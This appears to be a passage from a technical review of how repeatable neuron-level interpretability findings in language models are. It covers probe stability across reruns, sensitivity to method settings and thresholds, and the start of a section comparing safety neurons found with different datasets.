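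For AI-text detection, the average Jaccard similarity between two of the 15 probes for the same model ranges from 0.67 to 0.76 across models, with a mean of 0.73. On a scale where 0 is chance overlap (0.003) and 1 is this same-model mean, the average pair of different models scores (0.073 − 0.003) / (0.73 − 0.003), or about 0.10. Cohere and Mistral, the closest pair, score about 0.32, so even their neuron sets differ much more than sampling noise would explain.

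These positions are only rough, because they depend on the reruns being as independent of each other as the datasets are. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets from the same split share three quarters of their examples, which inflates the repeat overlap and makes the positions too low. Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the penalty strength and sample size to maximise agreement between reruns, which has the same effect. Cavus and colleagues obtained repeat overlaps of 0.45 to 0.69 using bootstrap samples, which have a similar flaw because they all come from one pool of examples.

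All three quantities must also refer to the same kind of set. The repeat overlap of 0.73 is between sets from single probes, while the 0.073 is between stable sets, which have already lost their least reliable neurons. This mismatch probably makes the positions too high, and the published averages are not enough to determine whether the two errors cancel.

Sample size has to match as well, since more data usually make a selection more repeatable. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) looks for neurons in one language model that have a counterpart in another, using from a thousand to a hundred million tokens of text for the matching. The sets found at successive steps become more alike as the amount of text grows. A repeat overlap measured with ten million tokens would therefore be an unfairly high standard for the overlap between neuron sets from two datasets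 of a hundred thousand tokens each.

The choice of formula still affects the position, because Jaccard doesn't rise in proportion to the number of shared neurons. Converting the averages for AI-text detection from Jaccard to Dice moves the typical pair's position from 0.10 to about 0.15. When the repeat overlap is close to chance, the denominator approaches zero and the position can take almost any value. The method then hasn't found a repeatable set on either dataset, so comparing the two datasets can't show whether they involve the same neurons.

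## How much the set changes when the method is simply rerun

Rerunning a method on the same model and the same kind of data rarely gives the same set of neurons. For probes that select small sets, the Jaccard similarity between runs ranges from roughly 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the study.

### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation is the choice of examples. A neuron's score is an estimate from a finite identification dataset, and a fresh sample gives a slightly different estimate. In studies of hallucination, the labels vary too, because the model's answers are sampled randomly. A question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time passes the H-Neurons procedure's ten-out-of-ten filter in only about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so two runs on the same questions end up with different training data.

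The random seed can control which answers the model samples, how the examples are divided into training and test data, and the order in which the fitting algorithm works through the neurons. The order should hardly matter. Fitting a logistic regression with an L1 penalty is a convex problem, so with fixed data and no exact ties, every seed leads to the same solution if the algorithm runs for long enough. A figure for stability "across seeds" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies what the seed changed.

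Small differences in score between runs can move neurons across the cut-off and so change the set. This affects more neurons when many of them score close to the cut-off. Correlated neurons make the set even less stable when the method selects only some of them, because it may select different ones each time.

### Two similar neurons under an L1 and an L2 penalty

A small numerical example shows how an L1 probe chooses between two nearly identical neurons.

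Suppose neurons A and B correlate at 0.95, and both activations are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. In one sample, A correlates with the label at 0.50 and B at 0.49. In a second sample, these two correlations are swapped. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the probe minimise half the mean squared error plus a penalty, either 0.4(|θ_A| + |θ_B|) or ½(θ_A² + θ_B²). Logistic regression behaves similarly.

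| Sample | Correlation with label (A / B) | L1 weights (A / B) | L2 weights (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.10 / 0 | 0.173 / 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.10 | 0.163 / 0.173 |

In the first sample, the L1 probe gives A a weight of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. It adds B only if B's correlation with what A leaves unexplained is greater than the penalty of 0.40. That correlation is 0.49 − 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.395, so B stays out. The probe selects {A} in the first sample and {B} in the second, so the Jaccard similarity is 0, even though the outputs of the two probes correlate at 0.95. The L2 weights barely change between the samples.

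The L1 probe drops B once B's correlation with the label falls short of A's by (1 − r)(a − λ), where r is the correlation between the neurons, a is A's correlation with the label and λ is the penalty. Here that threshold is 0.005. Even if both neurons were equally informative, the difference between their correlations with the label would have a standard deviation of about 0.009 across samples of 1,000 examples, assuming roughly normal data. As the neurons become more alike, the threshold shrinks faster than the sampling noise, so the probe more often keeps just one.

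An L2 ranking is steadier, but it isn't a neutral standard for judging an L1 set. For example, ten nearly identical neurons might each correlate with the label at 0.50, and one unrelated neuron at 0.20. The L2 probe spreads weight over the group, giving each of the ten about 0.045, and gives the unrelated neuron 0.10, so the unrelated neuron ranks first. The L1 probe drops that neuron and keeps one of the ten. The two rankings can therefore disagree completely on the same data, even without noise. Statisticians have long known about this behaviour of the L1 penalty, and Cavus and colleagues point to the elastic net, which combines both penalties, as the standard response.

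### A protocol for checking sparse probes

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks as a minimum standard for any claim that a sparse probe has located a behaviour:

1. Find each selected neuron's strongest correlation with an unselected neuron. It is a concern if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have one above 0.7 in absolute value.
2. Refit the probe at least five times on bootstrap samples (random draws from the training examples, with replacement). It is a concern if the average Jaccard similarity between the resulting sets is below 0.7.
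3. Refit with an L2 penalty and take equally many neurons from the top of its ranking. It is a concern if fewer than half of the L1 neurons are among them.
4. Suppress or double the activations of the selected neurons, and compare the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models. It is a concern if the average Jaccard similarity is at or near zero.

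The first three need only one dataset and one model. For Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

| Question set | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Bootstrap Jaccard | L1 neurons also in the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Every result misses its threshold, though BioASQ misses the one for bootstrap stability by only 0.01. These misses should not be given much weight, because the thresholds are only empirical guidelines, and Cavus and colleagues want systematic work to replace them.

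The bootstrap figures are also rough. Five refits give only ten pairs of sets, and two sets of four neurons can only have a Jaccard similarity of 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.60 or 1. For two sets of ten, a similarity of 0.47 corresponds to six or seven shared neurons. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, which makes the refits noisier than real reruns, but the samples share many examples, which raises the overlap.

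The three failures aren't independent evidence either. Correlated groups of neurons alone can make the L1 and L2 rankings differ, as in the example with ten similar neurons, so the third check partly repeats the first.

For TriviaQA, the diagnostics come from an independent replicate of the main experiment. The original run selected 9 neurons and the replicate 10, and detection was about equally good, with AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.820. The paper doesn't report the overlap between the two sets, which would measure repeatability more directly than the bootstrap. We would expect good detection despite an unstable selection if many different sets of neurons carry the same signal, as in the medical models that Vankadaru and colleagues studied, where a few hundred random neurons did as well as selected ones.

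### Does agreement across seeds show a real signal?

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports the largest set of reruns. Vaddi and Vaddi trained H-Neuron probes on six subjects in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning, for 60 experiments in total. They mainly wanted to test transfer between subjects, but they also retrained every probe with five seeds. The Jaccard similarity between the neuron sets from different seeds averaged 0.467, with a standard deviation of 0.078 and a range from 0.351 to 0.640. They conclude that the neurons "reflect genuine signal rather than artifacts of a particular random initialization".

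Chance can't explain this agreement. The smallest feature space the paper lists has about 322,000 neurons, and the set sizes it mentions range from 55 to 171. Even two random sets of 171 neurons from that space would have an expected Jaccard similarity below 0.0003.

However, if the reruns share most of their training examples, the probe can also select similar neurons by fitting the same accidental patterns each time. A good control would be to shuffle the labels once, train on the shuffled data with five seeds, and measure the Jaccard similarity again. Vaddi and Vaddi don't report this control, but one of their experiments comes close. For Llama-3.1-8B on finding vulnerabilities in code, the probe's AUROC was 0.537 (confidence interval 0.456 to 0.620), and a comparison with shuffled labels gave p = 0.6, so the probe found no detectable signal. Yet the lowest seed agreement in all 60 experiments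 was 0.351, so the sets in this one must have agreed at least that well. An average of 0.467 is therefore not far above a level that can occur without detectable signal.

The probes' performance is better evidence that most of them detect a real signal. In 57 of the 60 experiments, detection remained significantly better than with shuffled labels after correction for multiple tests. This supports the claim that the activations carry information about hallucination, but not the claim that these particular neurons are the ones that carry it. If the sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.467 means that about 36% of the neurons change from one seed to the next.

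The paper also doesn't specify what the seed changes. If it changed only the order of calculations, the sets should be almost identical, and an overlap of 0.467 would suggest that the algorithm stopped too early. If it changed the training data or the chosen penalty, which could vary by a factor of 10,000, differences in set size alone may have lowered the overlap. In *NeST* (2026), a study of safety neurons, sets found with different probe-training seeds had an average overlap of 0.77.

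Detection scores also vary between analyses. For Llama-3.1-8B on financial text, the main results give an AUROC of 0.890 and the robustness analysis gives 0.662. For legal text, the figures are 0.747 and 0.862. Such large swings are not surprising with test sets of only 80 and 88 responses, but they make it harder to draw conclusions from any single probe.

### How the selection settles as the data grow

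More data usually make a selection more repeatable. Blicharz and Grunwald measured this for their probes of AI-written text before choosing a sample size. Their "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's token vector. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity over 15 draws, with the average number of selected neurons in brackets, for probes that separate human writing from the text of three of their six models.

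| Texts per draw | GPT-4 | GPT-2 | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 (9) | 0.29 (3) | 0.14 (2) |
| 2,000 | 0.51 (29) | 0.46 (20) | 0.47 (21) |
| 3,500 | 0.62 (51) | 0.53 (49) | 0.55 (42) |
| 5,000 | 0.68 (65) | 0.58 (70) | 0.61 (57) |
| 7,500 | 0.75 (80) | 0.68 (103) | 0.72 (88) |

Part of this rise is an artefact, because larger draws from the same pool share more of their texts. The pool seems to have held about 10,000 texts, since a draw of that size would have used it up. Two random draws of 7,500 would then share about three quarters of their texts, while two draws of 1,000 would share about a tenth. With a much larger pool, the neuron sets at the bottom of the table would probably overlap less.

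With 500 texts, the same probes select no neurons, which counts as perfect stability (1.0) in the analysis, so stability scores mean little unless the set sizes are also reported.

The overlap between runs also depends on the penalty. In the comparison of GPT-4 with human writing, at 7,500 texts per draw, making the penalty 50 times weaker increases the average set from 18 to 283 neurons and lowers the Jaccard similarity from 0.81 to 0.54. This suggests that nearly every run finds the same core of neurons and that a larger group appears in only some runs. In the main GPT-4 experiment, the 15 probes selected 74 neurons each on average and 106 different neurons in total, 60 of which appeared in at least 12 runs.

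In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score each neuron separately, so correlated neurons don't compete for weight. They measure how far a neuron's contribution points in the same direction as the whole layer's output, averaged over many tokens. They then subtract a margin that grows with the uncertainty of the average, so neurons with erratic or scarce evidence rank lower. They used Python programming problems to select the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The set from 10 problems had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58 with the set from all 378. The similarity was 0.82 with 100 problems and 0.89 with 200.

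These figures are higher than the overlap between two separate samples would be, because each smaller sample is part of the full one. At 378 problems, the sample is the full set, so the overlap must be 1 for any method. If a neuron's score varies between problems with variance σ², the difference between its average over n problems and its average over all N has variance σ²(1/n − 1/N). The difference between its averages over two separate samples of n problems has variance 2σ²/n. With 200 of the 378 problems, the typical difference between two separate samples is about twice as large as the difference between one sample and the full set, where the overlap was 0.89.

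Larger components are selected more consistently across reruns than single neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looks for the parts of two protein language models that detect repeated sequences, using five seeds per model. In ESM-3, the five runs selected 180 different attention heads (separate units of an attention layer), and 149 of these appeared in at least four runs. The runs also selected 9,461 different neurons, of which 3,394 appeared in at least four. In ESM-C, the corresponding figures were 102 of 124 heads and 3,510 of 19,233 neurons.

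Matching neurons between models can take far more data. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues study "Rosetta Neurons", pairs of neurons from two independently trained models that are each other's closest match by correlation. They tested samples of a thousand to a hundred million tokens on Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and chose ten million for their main experiments to balance stability against computation.

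A thousand tokens are too few because each neuron has about 500,000 possible partners. Even if none were related to it, the best match would have a correlation of about 0.15 by chance, compared with 0.0015 for ten million tokens (assuming independent tokens and roughly normal activations). Many neurons also respond to rare features of text, which may not occur in a thousand tokens.

For one pair of image models, the overlap between the sets found at successive steps approaches 1 by 50,000 images. Dravid and colleagues also compared the sets found with real and computer-generated images, using a different pair of models, and got a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 with 25,000 to 50,000 images. With that many images, switching to a different kind of image probably changes the set more than drawing a new sample of the same kind.

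### Guarantees for the explanation of a single neuron

Even if a method finds the same neuron every time, the description of what the neuron responds to may change. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) analyses this problem for image models. The methods it covers all take a list of candidate concepts, such as "dog" or "signage", measure how well each matches the neuron's activations on a set of images, and pick the best match.

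Their first result limits how misleading the sample of images can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured match of every concept on the list is within r of its true value. If the measure is accuracy (the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present),

r = √(ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n),

where |C| is the number of concepts and n the number of images. The true match of the chosen concept is then at most 2r below that of the best one. With 1,198 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, 2r is about 0.02. Rare concepts are much harder to pin down by other measures. For AUROC, the formula has 2ρ(1 − ρ)n in place of 2n, where ρ is the share of images that show the concept. If that is one image in a thousand, 2r rises to 0.66, which guarantees almost nothing.

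The second result uses the bootstrap. Yan and colleagues resample the images 100 times and label the neuron each time. They then collect the labels, starting with the most frequent, until the collection covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. The guarantee assumes that the correct concept is on the candidate list and that its true match is better than every other concept's by some margin Δ. A single run then picks the wrong concept with a probability of at most p, which follows from setting r equal to Δ/2. If the correct concept is missing from the collection, at least 95 runs must have gone wrong. For independent runs, the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. (The printed theorem sums the binomial terms to a different limit, which would make the guarantee vanish when all 100 runs agree.)

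This result depends mostly on the runs being independent. If each run went wrong 90% of the time, the collection would still have about a 94% chance of containing the correct concept, because 100 independent runs would probably find it at least six times. But bootstrap samples all come from one set of images. If that set is unrepresentative, the runs will tend to make the same mistake, and the real probability can be much lower.

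The bootstrap measures stability without these assumptions. In three image models, the most frequent label for a neuron appeared in 51% to 67% of runs with CLIP-Dissect, a method that finds labels using an image–text model. With NetDissect, which compares activations with image regions labelled by people, the range was 28% to 91%. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because the neuron's activations are computed only once.

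Researchers can use resampling in the same way when they select neurons. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of units tied to one language, recomputes the selection on bootstrap samples and reports the average share of the original set that reappears. It also replaces any unit whose estimated effect is positive in too few samples (for example, fewer than 90%) with the next candidate.

The bound for concepts also applies to sets of neurons, with neurons in place of concepts. Suppose all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B are ranked by AUROC, using 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct answers. With 95% probability, every measured AUROC is within 0.13 of its true value, so any neuron that clears a fixed threshold by more than 0.13 truly belongs in the set. This bound is cautious, since the typical error for one neuron is only about 0.01. But among several hundred thousand neurons, many can lie within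 0.01 of the threshold, and a rerun is likely to add or drop some of those.

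## How settings and choice of method change the result

Two researchers can study the same behaviour in the same model with the same data and still report different neurons, because each must choose a scoring method, a set of tokens, a cut-off and other settings. A published neuron set normally reflects one combination of these settings. When researchers have varied them, changing one setting has sometimes left the set almost intact and sometimes replaced most of it.

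### The settings behind a published set

A score based only on activations can rank a neuron highly even if its output has no effect on later layers. A gradient-based score also requires the model's output to be sensitive to the neuron. Gradient-based scores differ in which output they use, which can be the probability of the model's most likely next token, the probability of the token that actually follows in the text, or the gap between the model's top two candidates. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* compares eight scores, selecting five neurons per layer with each and holding everything else fixed. Its results favour combining activation with gradient.

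Most scores start as one number per token, so the researcher has to choose which tokens to include and how to pool them. A method that scores only answer tokens can't select a neuron that is active only while the model processes the question. Averaging over tokens favours neurons that are moderately active throughout, whereas taking the maximum favours neurons that are very active on a single token. If neuron A scores 0.9 on one of 30 tokens and 0 on the rest, and neuron B scores 0.2 on all of them, B ranks higher by the average (0.20 against 0.03) but A does by the maximum. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, take the maximum, which fits their observation that a text about a culture doesn't express it in every token.

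The contrast or baseline determines which effects the score cancels out. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* takes the difference between a neuron's activations on two versions of an input, such as a sentence with "keys" and one with "key", and multiplies it by the gradient. A neuron that responds equally to both versions scores zero, even if the sentence as a whole depends on it heavily. The same neuron could rank near the top if the baseline were an activation of zero. Yamamoto and colleagues subtract each neuron's score on multiple-choice items with the question deleted, to exclude neurons that only handle the answer format. They also discard neurons that rank near the top on a reading task that involves country names but no cultural knowledge.

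The selection rule then determines how many neurons are chosen. A top-k cut fixes the number in advance, while a threshold lets it depend on how the scores are spread. With a penalty, the number also depends on how correlated the neurons are. Taking the top 1% of every layer guarantees that all layers are represented, but the top 1% of the whole model may come mostly from a few layers.

Yamamoto and colleagues selected the top 1% of ranked feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 12B, a cutoff they chose by measuring how switching neurons off affected performance. As they switched off more of the top-ranked neurons, performance on cultural questions fell sharply at first. Beyond the top 1%, it fell gradually and in parallel with performance on general tasks.

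### Different rankings of the same neurons

An early controlled comparison came from Antverg and Belinkov in 2021. They used three methods on the same data to rank multilingual BERT's 768 coordinates for each grammatical property:

- LINEAR trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the size of their weights.
- GAUSSIAN assumes that each neuron's values follow a normal distribution, and adds whichever neuron improves its classifier most at each step.
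- PROBELESS trains no probe and ranks neurons by how much their average value differs between, say, singular and plural words.

They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, property and layer, and compared the top 100 neurons from each method. In every combination, the three lists shared more than the 1.7 neurons expected by chance. LINEAR and PROBELESS usually overlapped most, which makes sense because both look for neurons that separate the classes.

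Researchers often judge a ranking by giving its top neurons to a probe and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They paired each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe, and also tried random and reversed rankings. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe also tended to memorise individual words, which raised its accuracy without improving its ranking.

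Even with the same linear probe, the best ranking depended on how many neurons the probe used. GAUSSIAN's ranking gave higher accuracy with only a few neurons, while LINEAR's gave higher accuracy with many.

PROBELESS usually did worse than the other methods in these tests, but it did best when the top-ranked neurons were used to edit the model. The edits shifted those neurons' values to make the model change a word's grammatical form but keep the word itself. For English tense in layer 2, this worked for 38% of predictions with 30 PROBELESS neurons, 39% with 60 LINEAR neurons, and 26% with 150 GAUSSIAN neurons.

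In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on current models, counting each row of any attention or feed-forward weight matrix as a "neuron". They compared integrated gradients (the gradual method that Dai and colleagues used), layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes credit for the output back through the layers) and a ranking that merges the two. When each method selected 30% of all rows, the average Jaccard similarity between selections was 0.63 to 0.68, against a chance level of 0.18. The merged ranking inflates this average because it derives from the other two.

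For refusal, however, the two original methods shared only a small fraction of their top rows. Zeroing either method's rows still made the models refuse requests involving hate or crime. As with the L1 and L2 probes that disagreed on hallucination neurons, several selections can serve the same purpose, so the low overlap doesn't mean that one method was wrong.

Repeatability isn't a good way to choose between scores. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows in Llama-3.1-8B using 8 text samples and again using 128, then compared the top 30% from each. The similarity was 0.93 for a ranking by average activation and 0.64 for relevance propagation. For each method, they then removed the 30% of rows ranked least important and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity was about 140,000 with the activation ranking and 830 with relevance propagation, so the more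 repeatable ranking had put rows that the model needed at the bottom.

### A test of settings on circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied settings more systematically, but they studied circuits rather than neuron sets. A circuit is a graph of the connections, called edges, between components such as attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. An edge's score is the change in the model's output when the signal along that edge is replaced with the signal from an altered prompt. Computing this exactly for every edge is slow, so most researchers use gradient-based approximations.

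The study tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: naming a year later than a given one (Greater-Than), working out which of two people receives something (indirect object), and matching a verb to its subject (agreement). It varied three settings: the approximation, how scores were combined across examples (sum or median), and the source of the replacement signal (an altered prompt or an average). The table shows some results for the instruct version of Llama. The number of edges each pair shares can be calculated from the published sizes and similarities.

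| Task | What changed | Edges in each circuit | Shared | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Replacement signal | 28 / 16 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Greater-Than | Replacement signal, and sum to median | 28 / 10 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Indirect object | Sum to median | 7 / 6 | 2 | 0.182 |
| Indirect object | Approximation, and sum to median | 9 / 6 | 1 | 0.071 |
| Agreement | Sum to median | 25 / 21 | 21 | 0.840 |

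The drop to 0.086 on Greater-Than comes mainly from switching from the sum to the median. Changing only the replacement signal gives a 16-edge circuit whose edges are all in the 28-edge circuit. The 10-edge circuit shares 3 edges with the 28-edge circuit, so it shares at most 3 with the 16-edge circuit, and their similarity is at most 3/23, or 0.13. On agreement, the same switch only removed four edges.

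The median matters so much because an edge's effect varies from one input to the next. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its mean, and the standard deviation of the approximate scores often exceeded their mean. An edge that has a huge effect on a few inputs but little effect on most can have a large sum and a median close to zero.

When Méloux and colleagues altered prompts by adding random noise to the input, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small also depended on the amount of noise. They recommend testing a range of such settings rather than reporting results for only one. They also suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their bootstrap average across all models and tasks was 0.56.

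These circuits are weak evidence about how the model works. The circuits in the table gave a different output from the full model on 69% of inputs in the indirect-object task and 75% in the agreement task, and it isn't surprising that such poor approximations differ from each other. The Greater-Than result is more informative because the 28-edge and 10-edge circuits shared only three edges, yet each disagreed with the model on only about 20% of inputs.

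The exact figures don't apply to neurons, because the edges connect components much larger than a neuron. The sets are also small, at 6 to 28 edges, so one extra shared edge can change the similarity considerably. But the same settings can affect the results of neuron studies, which also score components on individual inputs, combine the scores over a dataset and apply a cutoff.

### Three versions of the H-Neurons procedure

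The studies of hallucination neurons by Gao, Cavus and Vaddi follow the same basic procedure, but with different settings.

| Setting | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Size of contribution, divided by the layer's output | Same | Activation times length of output vector, with no division |
| Label | Ten answers all right or all wrong | Same, judged by text matching | Generated answer matched against the correct one |
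| Penalty | Best sum of detection accuracy and the model's performance with the neurons suppressed | Fixed in advance | Best detection in cross-validation |
| Neurons counted | Positive weights only | Any non-zero weight | Any non-zero weight |

On Gemma 3 4B and TriviaQA, Gao and colleagues selected about 35 neurons and Cavus and colleagues selected 9. Even if all 9 were among the 35, the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.26. The counting rule can't explain the difference, because counting only positive weights would have left Cavus and colleagues with 9 neurons or fewer.

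The penalty is a more likely cause. Researchers usually report it as C, the inverse of the penalty strength λ, and Cavus and colleagues fixed C at 1.0. How strict a given C is depends on the units of the score. If every score were 100 times smaller, the probe would need weights 100 times larger to make the same predictions, so the same C would act like a penalty 100 times stronger. A neuron's share of its layer's output is typically small, and would be around 0.01 in a layer of 10,240 neurons of similar strength pointing in random directions. C = 1.0 is therefore quite strict for this measure unless the researcher rescales the scores first.

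The number of examples also changes the result. The probe adds up its prediction errors over all examples but applies the penalty only once, so halving the data has about the same effect as doubling the penalty. Gao and colleagues collected questions until 2,000 had passed their filter, whereas Cavus and colleagues started with 2,000 and kept only those that passed, which left them with fewer examples and gave the penalty more weight.

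The two studies also label refusals differently. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model declined to answer, whereas Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer. Under the second method, a question that the model declines ten times counts as a hallucination, even though a model should decline when it doesn't know the answer. If there are enough such questions, the probe may select neurons that indicate refusal.

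Changing the prompt can change which neurons are found, even within one study. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer to general-knowledge questions, the number of neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-Mini-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. Given these sizes, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets can be at most 0.42 in either model. Detection improved in both models, so neither change was due to the probe failing. Some of the change may come from the penalty, which they chose separately for each experiment.

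### Thresholds for language neurons

The cut-off also matters a lot for neurons tied to one language. The usual method for finding them, from 2024, is LAPE (language activation probability entropy). For each neuron, it estimates the probability of a positive activation in each language, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. A neuron that is active on 30% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of six other languages has an entropy of 0.75. A neuron equally active in all seven languages has the maximum entropy, 1.95. LAPE selects the neurons with the lowest entropy.

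A neuron that is active on a single French token out of 100,000 and never in another language has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, so researchers require a minimum level of activity as well as low entropy. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) sets this minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities and selects neurons from the lowest 5% by entropy, where the usual cut is 1%. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts LAPE to cultures. It removes the inactive neurons first and then takes the lowest-entropy fraction of the rest, so its percentage refers to a smaller pool.

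The result also depends on how "active" is defined, as *Neural FOXP2* points out. LAPE normally uses the gate, σ(Gx), rather than the full activation z. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested both in Llama-3.1-8B. The gate is positive about a quarter of the time, and the rate differs between languages. The full activation is positive about half of the time in every language, which leaves LAPE almost no difference between languages to use in selecting neurons. The paper measures selectivity by replacing the selected neurons' activations and dividing the harm to the target language by the harm to the others. LAPE's selectivity fell from 22.8 with the gate to 4.5 with the full activation.

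The same paper proposes a successor to LAPE that compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activations between languages, including negative values. On the same model and text, LAPE selects 4,587 neurons and the successor selects 2,972 that it assigns to a single language. A revised LAPE that also rewards high activity selects 1,814. The original LAPE set and the successor's set share 989 neurons, a Jaccard similarity of 0.15. Random sets of these sizes would share about 30, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the neurons in each set are missing from the other. The sets differ partly by definition, because the successor puts neurons shared by several languages in a separate group.

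Some settings of the successor hardly change which neurons it finds. It approximates each distribution with a histogram, and using anywhere from 50 to 800 bins gives nearly the same neurons (a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.996 with the standard setting). Replacing its measure of overlap between distributions with one of three similar measures gives a similarity of 0.92 to 0.99. With the Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how large the activations are, the similarity drops to 0.47. Most of that drop occurs because the new set is larger, with 5,603 neurons that include about 92% of the original 2,972.

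The threshold has a much larger effect than the number of bars. With the same text and ranking in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, a 1% threshold selects 2,784 neurons, including those shared by several languages, and a 5% threshold selects 12,444. The smaller set lies entirely within the larger one, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.22.

### Overlap as a curve over set size

When two rankings are cut at the same depth, larger sets usually overlap more. Kuncheva's two toy rankings of ten neurons illustrate this:

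| Neurons kept from each ranking | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Kuncheva's index (chance = 0) | −0.11 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.11 |

The highest Jaccard similarity in the table is slightly lower than expected by chance. Two sets that each contain nine out of every ten neurons must share at least eight out of every ten, so even randomly chosen sets of that size have a high similarity.

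Chance explains only part of the rise in large models. Suppose that two analyses score every neuron, that both sets of scores are normally distributed, and that they correlate at 0.8. The two lists of the top 10% then share about 56% of their neurons (a Jaccard similarity of 0.39). The top 1% lists share 38% (0.23), and the top 0.01% lists share 19% (0.10). Chance overlap is negligible in the smallest lists, so it can't explain this pattern. A neuron usually reaches the very top of one ranking partly because of noise or the details of that analysis, which the other ranking doesn't share.

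Overlap can also fall as the sets get larger. If a few neurons score far above the rest, small sets will contain the same ones each time, and larger sets will add neurons that score barely higher than those left out. This probably happened in Blicharz and Grunwald's probes for AI-written text, where a weaker penalty gave larger sets but less overlap between runs.

A single overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing one study's figure for 35 neurons with another's for 3,500 is misleading. It is better to compute the overlap at many set sizes and plot it next to the chance and repeat overlaps at the same sizes. For a probe with an L1 penalty, researchers can vary the penalty instead of the cutoff.

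*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) plots such a curve for words instead of neurons. It compares the words that matter most for a language model's next-word predictions with those that matter most for predicting a reader's brain activity from the model. The IoU is about 0.1 to 0.2 when the threshold is the top 10% of words or fewer. It rises steadily as the threshold increases and stays above chance up to 80%. The paper also summarises each curve by the area under it.

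That summary would work less well for neurons if the horizontal axis were linear from 0% to 100%, because the range from 0.01% to 1%, where most published sets lie, would contribute at most 1% of the total area. A logarithmic axis gives that range more weight.

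## Safety neurons found with different datasets

Safety-trained language models refuse many harmful requests, and several research groups have looked for the neurons responsible. Two papers from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether the neurons found depend on the dataset used. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) found low to moderate overlap between the sets from ten datasets and concluded that current methods fail to find a stable region. *NeST* reports an average Jaccard similarity of 0.90 between the sets from two datasets and treats the neurons as a stable basis for further safety training. The two results conflict less than they appear to, but they do partly disagree.

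### Earlier evidence for stable safety neurons

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method finds nearly the same safety neurons when safety training is repeated with different seeds. They applied it to Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, keeping the 20,000 neurons whose activations changed most during the training. Across five repetitions, both the overlap between the sets and the rank correlation exceeded 95%. If "overlap" means the share of neurons in common, the Jaccard similarity was at least 0.90.

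Changing the training seed is a different test from changing the identification dataset. All five runs also started from the same base model, and neurons with very large activations in that model can change a lot even if training rescales them only slightly. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the base model rather than from safety training.

Chen and colleagues also varied the prompts, using datasets on safety, helpfulness and reasoning. They compared the effects of the sets of neurons they found, but did not count how many neurons the sets shared. They copied the activations of each set from the safety-trained model into a version without that training, and measured how much safer the responses became. Sets found with similar kinds of prompts had similar effects. Neurons found with one dataset also made responses safer on four other collections of harmful prompts. This suggests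 that sets from different datasets share a function, though they may not contain the same neurons.

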